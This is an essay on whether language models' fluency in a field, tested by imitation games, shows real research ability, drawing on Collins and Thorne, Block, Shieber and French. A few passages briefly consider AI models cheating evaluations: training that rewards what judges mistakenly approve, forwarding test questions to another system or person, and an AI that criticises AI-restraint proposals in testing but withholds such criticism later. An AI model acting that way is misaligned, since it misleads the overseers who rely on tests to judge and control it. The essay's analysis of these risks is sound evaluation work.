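The vaccine question is easy because scientists have written so much about it. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, base their main argument on questions that scientists have not yet settled. They say that a new scientific idea starts in conversation within a small, closed group. Most such ideas go no further, and the rest gradually reach emails, preprints and journals. Models learn from the written texts, so they miss the conversations in which specialists decide what deserves attention.

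Their best example is an early type of carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench. The laser did not work, because the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode was too long. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its way of mounting the capacitor, upside down just above the electrode, which kept the wire short. They did not need to know why this mattered. The explanation in terms of inductance, a wire's tendency to oppose rapid changes in current, became widely understood only later.

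A model trained on the early papers would probably have misled people in the same way as the circuit diagram. But the example does not show that talk made the difference, since a visitor could have seen where the capacitor was. It also shows that a reader's disadvantage can be temporary, because once someone had published the explanation, a reader could learn it without visiting anybody. Someone who reads the literature can even be better informed than someone who talks to the experts. Collins misjudged gravity gradients in 2015, although physicists had published the correct account in 2011.

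Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation, provided the people exchanging them already know each other. Models therefore lack access to private discussion more than they lack the sound of speech. Fields differ in how much discussion they keep private, and alignment researchers hold some of theirs on public forums. A group could also give a model its email archive.

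Collins's experience suggests that an archive might not be enough. In September 2015, when LIGO's detectors picked up their first gravitational wave, he saved 104 emails from the first two days of discussion. They came from 45 people, of whom he knew only about 20. He estimates that a few years earlier he would have known about 40. He could read every message, but he often could not tell how seriously to take it because he did not know the sender. When he told one physicist that an argument seemed very weird, the physicist agreed but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. A model with the same archive might learn something about the senders by comparing years of their messages with what later proved correct, but it is unknown whether that would match what Collins once learned from talking with people over lunch.

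Collins accepted in 2024 that models might one day understand speech and recognise objects well enough to acquire the equivalent of a family upbringing. He and Thorne now imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their conversation, as Collins did over 45 years. They think the model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but admit Collins lacks one too. He passed his imitation game without one, so its absence can't explain why a model would fail.

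They also warn that letting models learn continually from speech would be dangerous, because no social structure would control what the models took in. That is a reason for caution about building such a system, but it doesn't suggest the system would fail to learn the field.

### Papers that physicists ignore

Collins expects models to be weakest at domain discrimination, or knowing whom to take seriously. In a study he published in 2014, he sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper claiming that LIGO's interferometers could not detect the waves they were built to find. Its author was a physics professor, and one respondent said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists still chose not to study it, and Collins asked them why.

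Collins and Thorne list eight reasons. Collins himself supplied one, that physicists' training directs their attention to some work and away from the rest. The others came from the respondents. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never come across this paper or a similar one by him. The author had little record of scientific achievement. The paper and the journal relied heavily on the same small circle of authors and citations. Something was wrong with the style. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, and physicists had stopped paying attention to those long ago.

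Collins and Thorne regard nearly all of these judgements as tacit. Yet an outsider with a good database could check several of them, including the author's record, the journal's standing and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody can say how much self-citation is too much, and joke that their own paper might fail the test. Style is also visible in the text, and in one case an insider could put part of his sense of it into words. *Automating the Horae* (2016) quotes a physicist on a different paper, whose author he did not consider a crank. He warned that its diagrams would make readers suspicious, because physicists have such pictures in their heads but "know to keep them private" or explain them very precisely.

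Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017) had already reported, in *A note concerning primary source knowledge*, that a computer program would have flagged the paper from the 2014 study. The program is a filter used by arXiv, a server where physicists post papers before publication, to pick out submissions that need a closer look. It compares a paper's technical vocabulary with that of existing research communities, then examines how the author uses very common words. In the year to July 2015, human moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and the filter had flagged 88% of the rejected papers that it could process.

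But the filter did not flag Weber's 1996 paper on gamma-ray bursts. By about 1975, most of the field had stopped believing his claims of detection. When Collins asked around in the late 1990s, he found no physicist who had read the new paper, although its result would have deserved a Nobel Prize if correct. Nothing in the paper's wording showed that physicists were ignoring it. The filter also did not flag a 1978 paper on the pressure of sound waves, which Reyes-Galindo had cited in his own work as a physicist. A senior co-author who had published in acoustics approved the citation, but a referee objected that the paper belonged to a "silly polemic" and recommended other sources. Domain discrimination can therefore be so narrow that even physicists working close to a topic lack it.

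Unlike the filter, a language model can draw on what other people have written about Weber's paper. Collins has described the physicists' indifference in several publications, so a model could repeat his verdict without any skill in judging papers. A fair test would use papers that specialists ignore and that nobody has criticised in print. Collins and Thorne concede that models might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from written sources alone, but object that such statistical criteria would rule out all innovation, whereas physicists know that they might be missing an unknown Einstein. But physicists who ignore a paper because they have never heard of its author run the same risk, as some of them told Collins.

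### Questions only an insider would ask

Models do well on questions whose answers are widely available. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave an unmodified ChatGPT 5.1 eleven basic questions about gravitational waves and the fine structure constant, which describes the strength of electromagnetism. Two physics professors each marked every answer out of ten. The 22 marks ranged from 6 to 10 and averaged 7.9.

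A panel of models had much more trouble with two further questions, which Collins wrote. One was whether interferometers could detect a "breathing" wave, which would stretch and squeeze space equally in every direction at right angles to its path. Most of the answers were bland descriptions of how detectors work. Others included bizarre suggestions that only made sense if physicists could turn a detector with arms kilometres long, or knew in advance when a wave would arrive and from where.

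The other prompt was for a journal article announcing that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models flagged that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None flagged that the signal from such a heavy black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to identify.

Collins and colleagues concede that these failures are perhaps not very surprising, because writing the questions took a lot of expertise. They also had no human answers for comparison. Physicists from another specialism might have missed the frequency problem too, given how poorly such physicists did in Collins's 2015 test. The models were also told to write an article, not to check the claim. A colleague with interactional expertise would probably have objected anyway, so the question might work well in an imitation game.

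Carrying out an impossible request without comment resembles one of the 13 weaknesses in a list that Collins and Thorne published with Evans and Paul Newbury in June 2026. Three are failures to reflect on what the model knows, four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The researchers trace them mainly to the sources from which models get their information. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes what the researchers call a "response imperative", the tendency to answer even without a reliable basis. They contrast it with the "classroom sensibility" through which people learn when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty.

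The list's examples show that each problem can happen, but not how often it does or whether people would avoid it. Some of the problems may also be easy to reduce. Jones and Bergen, for instance, stopped GPT-4.5 from displaying too much knowledge by telling it to play an ignorant teenager.

### Goats after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne compared models with people on the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. She should accept, because her first choice had a one-in-three chance of being right, so the remaining box has a two-in-three chance.

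In 2023 Colin Fraser reported that ChatGPT gave this answer even when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see through them. Later versions got the glass doors right. Collins and Thorne argue that people had probably discussed the example online or developers had corrected it by hand, and that the model had not become better at reasoning. To test this, they wanted a variation that nobody had discussed.

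In late April 2025 they asked 20 models about a few survivors of an apocalypse who agree to play the Monty Hall game. The contestant chooses box A, the host opens box C to reveal a goat, and the models were asked whether the contestant should switch to box B. All 20 advised switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but it didn't change their advice. Claude replied, "Even in a post-apocalyptic world with limited resources, the math remains the same." None of the answers took into account that a hungry survivor without petrol might prefer a goat. If so, the contestant should stay with box A, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one.

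Collins and Thorne also explained the original problem and its solution to a group of people, then asked them the new question. They received 14 replies and kept 10, all of which raised the possibility that a goat was now worth more. Six of the 10 advised staying, although two of those six wrongly put the odds at 50:50. One person suggested taking the goat in the open box C, which is the best choice if the rules permit it.

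Counting the four excluded human replies still leaves a large difference between people and models. Two of the four gave an answer without an explanation, and two focused on disputing the original solution. Collins and Thorne admit that they may not have asked clearly enough for explanations. They were stricter with people than with models, since they kept every model that failed to mention the goat's value. The fairer figure for people is therefore 10 out of 14, compared with 0 out of 20 for models. If the 10 replies that mentioned the goat's value had fallen at random among all 34, the chance that all 10 would have come from people is about 1 in 130,000. This calculation treats the models as independent, but OpenAI made six of them and Google made four.

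The wording of the question is a more serious problem, because it leaves out what the contestant wants. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* (2024) includes the line "You really want the car" when it states the puzzle, and *The Three Doors Problem...-s* (2010) also assumes that the player wants it. Survivors who agree to play "the Monty Hall game" might be agreeing to play for the car. One of the human respondents made nearly this point, saying that if they still wanted the car, the apocalypse changed nothing. The models' advice was therefore correct if the survivors wanted the car, and their mistake was to overlook the possibility that they didn't. Unlike the models, the people had just heard the ordinary version, so they had reason to wonder why the questioner was now asking about an apocalypse.

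Even so, noticing what a question leaves unsaid is part of being a good colleague, and no model did it. The result supports Collins and Thorne, but only for those models in April 2025.

### Newer models and a golden sheep

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the apocalypse question on 2026 models. A rerun would be hard to interpret because the question and its intended answer are now online. Collins and Thorne predicted for this reason that models would answer it correctly within a year or two.

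Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) report the closest newer test in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* They gave probability problems to eight recent models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without a step-by-step reasoning mode. In one problem, the contestants want a particular sheep because a billionaire will pay a great deal for its return. The host, who does not know that it is special, opens at random one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. The contestants should stay with their first choice, which wins two times in three. If they had chosen the special sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one, but if they had chosen the car, he would have done so only half the time.

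Several models still said to switch. Unlike the apocalypse question, this problem states what the contestants want, so ambiguity can't explain the error. Across all the problems, the models averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones, and they did over 20% worse on famous puzzles when the researchers disguised them. Collins and Thorne call this kind of failure "overshadowing", where a model misses a small change to a familiar problem because so much has been written about the familiar version. In one of their examples, GPT-4o gave a cat a 50% chance of being alive even though it was already dead when it went into the box.

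The models were also easily misled. When the researchers added a wrong answer with a plausible argument that another model had produced, average accuracy fell by 34% relative to the original score. Being unable to tell which arguments to discount is much like lacking domain discrimination. But Avena and colleagues tested no people, and they chose problems on which human intuition is also unreliable, so their results don't show that a person would have done better.

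One of their findings counts against Collins and Thorne. Most models did markedly better on the counterintuitive problems when they reasoned step by step. The versions of a model with and without this reasoning probably learned from much the same text, so a difference in what people had written is unlikely to explain the improvement. Collins and Thorne say they don't deny improvements of this kind, and the evidence supports that position better than their broader claim that models seem to be getting cleverer "only because humans are getting cleverer".

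Collins and Thorne report another case that is awkward for their argument. Collins tried a version of the puzzle in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on the way to their boxes, leaving a trail. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, which Collins and Thorne find puzzling. Perhaps it had learned something general from discussions of the glass doors. But if a model can apply an old discussion to a new case, people don't need to have discussed every case first.

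### New proofs and hypernormal science

Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail "as soon as new kinds of questions are asked" that the written record does not discuss. They also say that models match doctoral students in searching the literature but not in original thought. Mathematics is a good test of both claims, because nobody can look up the proof of an unsolved problem.

Avena and colleagues say that language models have made research-level contributions to mathematics. They cite a May 2026 OpenAI preprint, *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. It concerns a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. They also cite a problem from Epoch AI's collection of open problems about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points.

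These results do not refute the claim about new kinds of questions, because mathematicians had discussed Erdős's question for 80 years without answering it. But a new proof counts against the claim that models only search the literature, and nobody had written down the solution for a model to learn from.

Collins and Thorne reply to such cases by describing some sciences as "hypernormal", meaning that researchers disagree so little about assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology. They see no reason why machines should not contribute to such a field, since its progress is limited by time and money rather than by a need for creativity. If computers do produce new knowledge somewhere, they write, "those domains must be close to being hypernormal domains".

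The word "must" makes the claim untestable, because if a machine's success is itself the evidence that a field is hypernormal, no success could count against the theory. Failures fit the theory just as easily, since Collins and Thorne can blame them on too little writing about a problem or, in the case of overshadowing, on too much. They acknowledge that the apocalypse result would fit either explanation.

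Someone could repair the claim by classifying fields before testing machines in them. Mathematics shows why this would be useful, because it fits only half of the description of a hypernormal field. Mathematicians agree almost completely on what counts as a proof, but few would say they needed only time and money to answer Erdős's question. If the criterion is agreement, machines should do well in mathematics however much creativity a proof requires. If the criterion is that the work doesn't require creativity, a machine's solution to a famous open problem is evidence against Collins and Thorne. Alignment research has few agreed standards of success and looks far from hypernormal on either criterion, so the theory predicts that machines will struggle to contribute to it.

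A similar fix would work for the puzzles. Researchers could write many questions like the one about the apocalypse, keep them private, and give them to each new generation of models and to a group of people. If the models' scores rose steadily, public discussion of those particular questions could not explain the improvement.

### How a model learned and what it can do

Much of the dispute is about how models acquired their competence. Collins and Thorne decline to explore whether models have human-like understanding. Their conclusion that the intelligence "is in the humans" is about where a model's answers come from. Physicists could accept that conclusion and still be unable to tell a model from a colleague. By Reyes-Galindo and Duarte's definition, a model that has learned only by reading can't have interactional expertise, no matter how it answers a judge's questions.

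The disagreement about ability is narrower. It concerns what specialists know but have not written down, and how a player handles a question that nobody has discussed. An imitation game could help settle it. For example, a judge could give both players three new, competently written papers from her field that nobody has yet commented on publicly, and ask which one her colleagues will ignore and why.

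## What indistinguishable talk proves about ability

Suppose a panel of alignment researchers questions an AI for hours, on new papers as well as old ones, and can't tell it from a colleague. How much more confident they should be that it can do research depends on how often a system that could only talk about research would also pass. If such a system would pass nearly as often as a capable one, the panel has learned very little about the AI's research ability.

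### How far a pass should change a belief

A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number:

Likelihood ratio = chance that a capable researcher passes ÷ chance that a merely fluent candidate passes

The panel starts with its own odds that the candidate can do research and multiplies them by the ratio. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the panel gives a candidate a 20% chance of being able to do research, which is odds of 1 to 4. Among human candidates, capable researchers might pass 95% of the time, and people who have only picked up some of the field's talk might pass 5% of the time. The ratio is then 19, so a pass raises the odds to 19 to 4, or a chance of about 83%.

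Now suppose the candidate is an AI that learned from the field's papers and online discussions. A capable system still passes 95% of the time, but a merely fluent one passes 80% of the time. The ratio is about 1.2, so a pass raises the panel's estimate only from 20% to about 23%. Out of 100 such systems, 20 can do research and 19 of those pass, but 64 of the other 80 also pass, so 64 of the 83 systems that pass can't do research.

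| Candidate (invented figures) | Capable ones pass | Merely fluent ones pass | Estimate before the test | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 5% | 20% | 83% | 1% |
| AI trained on the field's text | 95% | 80% | 20% | 23% | 6% |

A fail changes the estimate for the AI more than a pass does, because the example assumes that nearly every capable system passes. But a very able machine might give itself away with answers no human could produce, as Feigenbaum pointed out. If capable systems passed only half the time and merely fluent ones still passed 80% of the time, a pass would lower the panel's estimate to about 14%.

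Ten passes in a row would raise the estimate from 20% to 58% if each were independent evidence. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a system fluent enough to pass one such conversation will probably pass the next. The panel would do better to find questions that merely fluent systems usually get wrong. If such questions cut a merely fluent system's chance of passing from 80% to 20%, a single pass would raise the estimate from 20% to 54%.

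### Why fluency means more in a person

People usually become fluent in a specialist field by spending years in it, and most people who do so are learning to do its work. A doctoral student who can explain why a laser keeps drifting out of alignment has probably spent many evenings realigning one. Collins and Evans remark that the more deeply people are immersed in a practice, the more of its talk they are likely to hear. A judge who hears fluent talk can therefore infer that the speaker has spent years in the field, and so can do its work.

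The inference from talk to ability fails for someone who spent years around the work without doing it. A panel that knew it was testing a sociologist who had gone to physics conferences for decades should expect him to talk well whether or not he could do physics, so his pass would hardly change its opinion of his ability. One contributor to *Faking It*, an online forum discussion of Collins's test, was not surprised by the result because he guessed that 30 years of osmosis was about as good as six years of graduate school, "at least at a conversational email level".

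A language model's fluency comes from text, so a judge can't use it as a sign of years spent doing the work. The model may have read a thousand accounts of failed experiments without ever having to find out why one failed. It may still be able to do research, and the training that improves its talk may also improve its research. But researchers have to measure how closely the two abilities are linked in models, and can't assume the link is as strong as it is in people.

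Training a model to satisfy judges can further weaken the connection between passing and ability. A model trained on people's rankings of its answers gets better at whatever those people approve of. That includes good technical work if they can recognise it, and otherwise whatever they mistake for it. Capable systems in the invented example already pass 95% of the time, so this training mostly helps systems that are only fluent. If it raised their chance of passing from 80% to 90%, a pass would raise the panel's estimate that a system is capable from 20% to only 21%.

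Collins's test may show what such judges prefer. In *Faking It*, someone who had heard Collins lecture recalled a question about whether an interferometer could measure a distortion that affected both of its arms equally. Collins later put a similar question, about a "breathing" wave, to language models. In the test, Collins answered no, because the instrument works by comparing the arms. The physicist answered yes in principle, because someone could time the light in a single arm, although the difference would usually be too small to measure. According to the listener, Collins said that the panel had marked him right and the physicist wrong because it expected the answer "no". The listener thought the physicist was completely right, but that the physicist's answers looked evasive while Collins's seemed more confident even when they were wrong.

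This anonymous recollection dates from a week after the lecture, so it is weak evidence about the test. But if it is accurate, a system trained on that panel's marks would have learned to give the expected answer and sound sure of it.

Developers can sometimes get a similar effect without any training. Jones and Bergen doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human just by instructing it to play a teenager, although the instructions gave the model no new abilities.

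### Speaking Italian and catching a cold

Philosophers have mostly asked whether a pass would show that a machine thinks. Turing defended judging machines by their performance on the grounds that we can't look inside other people's minds either, and ordinarily accept that they think because of how they behave. The idea that conversation is a demanding test is much older. Descartes was confident that no machine could think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a machine that could reply meaningfully to whatever anyone said to it would be evidence against him.

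The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the disagreement over Turing's test with two comparisons. If Pietro has just talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly for a friend to say that he is only faking his fluency to get a scholarship, because speaking like that is what being fluent means. But a boy who wants to miss school can fake a cold by coughing and staying in bed without having the germ. People who accept Turing's test think that intelligence is like fluency. Those who reject it think that intelligence, like a cold, requires some further cause behind the outward signs, though they disagree about what that cause is.

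Research ability is more like speaking Italian than like having a cold, because a researcher shows it openly by producing results. But conversation is usually the wrong place to look for it. Even if Pietro correctly described in Italian every step of cooking a Neapolitan dinner, that would not prove he could cook one. People could find out by asking him to cook, without needing a theory of his mind.

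Shieber (2004) states that we can conclude something is a metre long if we can't distinguish it from a metre-long object "with regard to the pertinent property", which is length. A conversation compares the players in the pertinent property if the question is whether an AI can discuss alignment, but not if the question is whether it can carry out an experiment.

Shieber also recounts an exchange from the 1970s that fits the likelihood ratio. The philosopher James Moor argued that a pass is good evidence of thought, but not proof. Douglas Stalker replied that thought would then have to be the best explanation of the pass, and he offered a better one, that the machine was following a computational procedure. For research, the rival explanation is fluency, and the ratio measures how much better one explanation accounts for the pass than the other.

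### A machine with every answer on file

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even a perfect conversation would not prove that a machine was intelligent. He first pointed out how easily people are fooled. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

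To avoid depending on gullible judges, Block imagined a machine that would always reply sensibly. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps as the replies of a single character, such as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When she answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth. Because the machine finds every reply by looking it up, Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can respond sensibly to anything she types for an hour.

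Block did not think anyone was likely to build this machine. One rough calculation he considered puts the number of stored conversations at 10¹⁵⁰⁰, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his conclusion and argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings.

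Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible but argues that judges could rule it out in practice. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character doubles the number of possible conversations on average. Physicists' estimates suggest that the universe can hold about 10¹²⁰ bits, and Shieber generously allows 10²⁰⁰. Even with that allowance, there are more possible conversations than the universe could store after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at normal speed. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, about 800 words would be enough to rule the machine out.

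One sensible conversation of that length could still be luck, so Shieber has the judge hold many, chosen at random from everything she might say. By his formula, a machine that can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations has less than 1 chance in 500 of doing so in three-quarters of a sample of 100. For a sample of 300, he gives the chance as about 1 in 10 billion. His formula actually gives about 1 in 140 million, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

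Shieber assumed that the judge could ask about anything, and a test confined to alignment allows fewer possible conversations. But if the restriction halved the information in each word, the judge would need only twice as many words to compensate. Today's language models also store far less information than the universe could, so a model that talks sensibly for an hour can't be relying on Block's complete list of conversations.

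Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether there is a better argument against the test. His result has limited bearing on research ability, because his many conversations establish a general capacity to talk sensibly, which the merely fluent system in the invented example already has. After a thousand conversations, a panel could be almost certain that the AI was fluent and still not know whether it could do research. Block's argument is also about thought in general, and many people who can think would be hopeless at research.

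One part of Block's argument does apply to research. He describes Jones, who seems brilliant because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Block concludes that the more a performance echoes someone else's intelligence, the more it misleads us about the performer's own. Suppose a judge asks an AI for the main weakness of a new evaluation method, and it gives an insightful answer that a researcher posted on a forum two years ago. The judge has learned that the researcher was perceptive and that the AI could find the right point and apply it, which is useful but much less than thinking of it.

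Jones's trick is also a practical problem, because an AI with network access could forward the judge's questions to a better system, or to a person, and send back the replies. Shieber describes a similar fraud against identity-checking systems, in which an impostor passes every challenge on to the genuine person. Test organisers would therefore need to know what the AI can contact.

People who only read the transcript are in a weaker position than the judge, because the conversation would look just as impressive if she had kept to subjects she knew the system handled well. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and notes that the only way to be sure of avoiding one is to ask the questions yourself. A laboratory that published an impressive technical conversation with its own model would face this doubt even if it had acted honestly.

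### Seagulls and teddy bears

The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought the test demands too much. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide to certify that something can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail. French thought Turing's test similarly detects only humanlike intelligence.

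French's evidence was a type of question that seems easy to people, such as how good a name "Flugly" is, from 0 to 10, for a child's teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place. The judge collects answers from a sample of people beforehand and sees which player comes closer to their average. French argued that the answers depend on many associations people form by living a human life, and that the judge would catch a machine that had not lived one. He thought banning these questions would not help, because nobody could separate them from ordinary ones.

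Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, disagreed with French and argued that a computer with no body could answer subcognitive questions using a simple algorithm. If Turney is right, a good answer to such a question does not show that the player has lived a human life.

An AI with odd opinions about teddy bears might still be an excellent alignment researcher. But a judge could adapt French's method to research by asking a player to rate, from 0 to 10, how suspicious it would be of a complicated experiment that worked the first time, or how much it would worry about a result that disappeared when someone tidied the code. The judge could then compare the answers with ratings collected in advance from experienced researchers. Someone who had read only finished papers might do badly, because papers seldom describe false starts. A close match would be better evidence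 of research experience than a correct account of a published method, although Turney's reply suggests that a machine might also learn such answers from researchers' written complaints.

### Reviewers, managers and ambassadors

Much scientific work consists of judging what other people do or plan to do. Collins and Evans think interactional expertise is essential to peer review and committee discussions, and is a principal resource for managers of technical projects. A manager may have to decide whether one team's delay is a reason to change another team's design, though she could not do either team's job. If a pass shows that an AI has interactional expertise, it might justify some trust in the AI's technical judgement, even if the AI could not produce its own research.

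Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, describe another role of this kind, which they call the ambassador. Before the first detection of gravitational waves, physicists needed astronomers to point telescopes quickly wherever in the sky a signal might have come from. Some physicists therefore spent time with astronomers to learn how they thought, then spoke for them when the physicists planned joint observations. In a December 2016 email, a physicist told colleagues that their astronomical partners would prefer more alerts to fewer. An AI might play a similar role between a team that studies the inner workings of models and a team that writes safety policy, by telling each how the other would react to a proposal.

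Collins and colleagues contrast this with work that people can specify completely in advance. A contractor can install a seismometer of a given sensitivity in a given place without knowing that it will help gravitational-wave physicists discard signals spoiled by ground movement. The Cardiff researchers hired a software firm to write the program for their imitation games. They expected the firm to adjust the program as it came to understand what they needed, but it charged extra for anything outside the original specification. They ended up employing their own programmer, who became part of the research team. An AI that could discuss a project's aims as a colleague would is at least a candidate for a job like that programmer's.

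A conversation tests judgement more directly than it tests the ability to run experiments, because reviewers exercise judgement through their comments. The judge can describe a planned experiment and ask which results would leave the question open. Suppose, again with invented figures, that systems with sound technical judgement pass such a test 95% of the time and systems without it pass 40% of the time. A pass would then raise the estimated probability that a system has sound judgement from 20% to 37%. This 17-point rise is modest, but much larger than the three points that a pass added to the estimate of research ability.

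The human examples are limited evidence that talk alone can give someone good judgement, because most reviewers and managers have done research themselves, often in a neighbouring field, and the ambassadors were working physicists. Collins and Evans call expertise carried over from another field "referred expertise", and they admit that it is unclear whether managers belong with people who only talk or with contributory experts who use their experience elsewhere. A manager may judge the schedule for one large detector well because she has struggled with another. If so, her good judgement is no evidence that talk alone would have been enough.

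Trusting an adviser requires believing that she will share what she knows, as well as that she is competent. A referee who can find the flaw in a plan may keep quiet about it. Similarly, an AI might criticise a proposal for restraining AI systems superbly during a test, but not do so every time it matters. Passing the test is evidence that the AI can give such criticism, but not that it will choose to give it later.

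### Advice without authority

After his argument with Barish, Collins did not claim a say in the physics, and wrote that decisions in a specialised science should remain with its core set, the scientists directly involved in the question. Collins and Evans explain that the grounds were "sociological not epistemological", since Barish was responsible for the decision and Collins was not. This makes Collins's position a less serious objection than it may seem to trusting an AI on the strength of similar expertise.

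An AI is not in Barish's position either, because it does not answer for a failed project as a director does. A laboratory could follow Collins's rule by leaving decisions to the people responsible for them, and still invite the AI's criticism and take it seriously.

The two men differed in more than responsibility, since Collins never estimated how serious his objection was. A panel that wants to rely on an AI's judgement should therefore ask it how serious each flaw is and what evidence would change its assessment. An AI that lists ten possible problems but can't identify which one would ruin the experiment hasn't done the hardest part of the review.

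Collins also suggested an exception to his rule. In *Gravity's Shadow*, he imagined that strong gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near overhead power lines. Whether to take a doubtful detection seriously would then matter to the public as well as to physicists, and he suspected that interactional expertise might count for more. Collins and Evans explain that scientists tend to gloss over small uncertainties so that they can reach a conclusion and get on with their work, and that a well-informed outsider could point out those uncertainties. The physicists should keep their view on whether strong waves exist, but they might tell the government that a doubt too small to justify more research for physics' sake was large enough to justify caution when lives were at risk.

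Alignment is more like this imagined case than like the real argument about noise, because wrongly judging a system safe could harm people far outside the field. That is a reason to want critics who understand the technical work and keep raising its uncertainties, even if they have no authority to decide. An AI that passed a demanding test could be one of these critics.

But Collins and Evans insist that the outsider in this example must really have interactional expertise. They worry that people will use the term to justify contributions to technical debates without first establishing the expertise. Calling an AI an interactional expert would add nothing to what the test had shown, and it could do harm if people who had never seen the questions deferred to the AI because of the title.

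### A blurred boundary

The writer Daniel Davies doubts that the two kinds of expertise differ as sharply as Collins and Evans claim. In a 2006 Guardian article, which *Faking It* quotes, he asked whether Collins had simulated an understanding of physics or really understood it: "If a layman can intelligently discuss the physics, then surely he understands the physics?" Collins could accept most of this, since he has always claimed to understand the physics, though he denies that he can do it.

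Davies returned to the subject some twenty years later in *faking versus making*, with harder cases. He thinks someone with only interactional expertise could obviously co-author a journal article that reviews the literature, and quite possibly one that reports substantial original research, where co-authors might find such a person helpful. He also asks how that person differs from the head of a laboratory who hires people and sets priorities but has not done an experiment in a decade. If this scientist pays a professional writer to describe her research in a grant application, it is hard to say what level of expertise produced the text. One of his readers concludes that the heads of big laboratories, whose work has become management and grant writing, would be easier to automate than their students.

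The cases show that one person can contribute without doing every part of the work, and that contributions come in degrees. They don't show that the laboratory head and the grant writer know the same things. The laboratory head once did experiments, and if her students reported an implausible result, she might recognise a mistake she had made herself. *faking versus making* allows for this. Davies thinks the distinction matters even if nobody can say exactly where the line falls, because in some situations a person who is faking will suddenly be found out.

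He suspects that for machines the answer depends on the field. In mathematics, a new theorem can follow from existing work. He compares language models' results there to Thomas Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality, which connected two parts of the literature and made explicit something that had been implicit in it. He thinks the distinction matters more in fields where authorities disagree and later work can overturn a result. Alignment is such a field, so he thinks a machine that has mastered its literature is more likely to fail in a situation the literature doesn't cover. He offers this as a guess and says he is still not sure how sharp the distinction is.

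Collins and Evans hold that nearly all expertise is mostly interactional, which makes the gap between talking and doing smaller than their two labels suggest. But the part that someone who can only talk lacks may still be decisive. A surgeon who knew everything her colleagues knew but could not control a scalpel would have most of their expertise and still be unable to operate.

If there is no sharp line, the question "Can it do research?" is too coarse for a likelihood ratio, and a panel could instead ask about one task at a time. A pass would be strong evidence that an AI can summarise a dispute, weaker evidence that it can choose between two experimental designs, and weaker still that it can find out why a training run keeps failing. Conceptual alignment work is an exception, because a player can produce its arguments during the test. If a judge asks for a new objection to a published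 argument, and the AI gives a sound one that nobody seems to have made, the judge has seen it do a small piece of research.

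## How well AI systems do research, compared with how well they discuss it

Nobody seems to have tested the same AI system with both an imitation game and a research project. The evidence on whether systems that discuss research well also do it well therefore comes from studies that measured one or the other, or that evaluated the same idea before and after somebody tried it.

### Proposals before and after the experiments

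Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to each write a research proposal on prompting, which is wording instructions to get better answers from a language model. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who had written which. They rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.6 against 4.8 out of 10) and the two sets as about equally good overall.

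The researchers also ran a small trial, close to an imitation game with finished texts, in which experts tried to tell the restyled AI proposals from the human ones. They were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The human proposals may have been easy to match, because 37 of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

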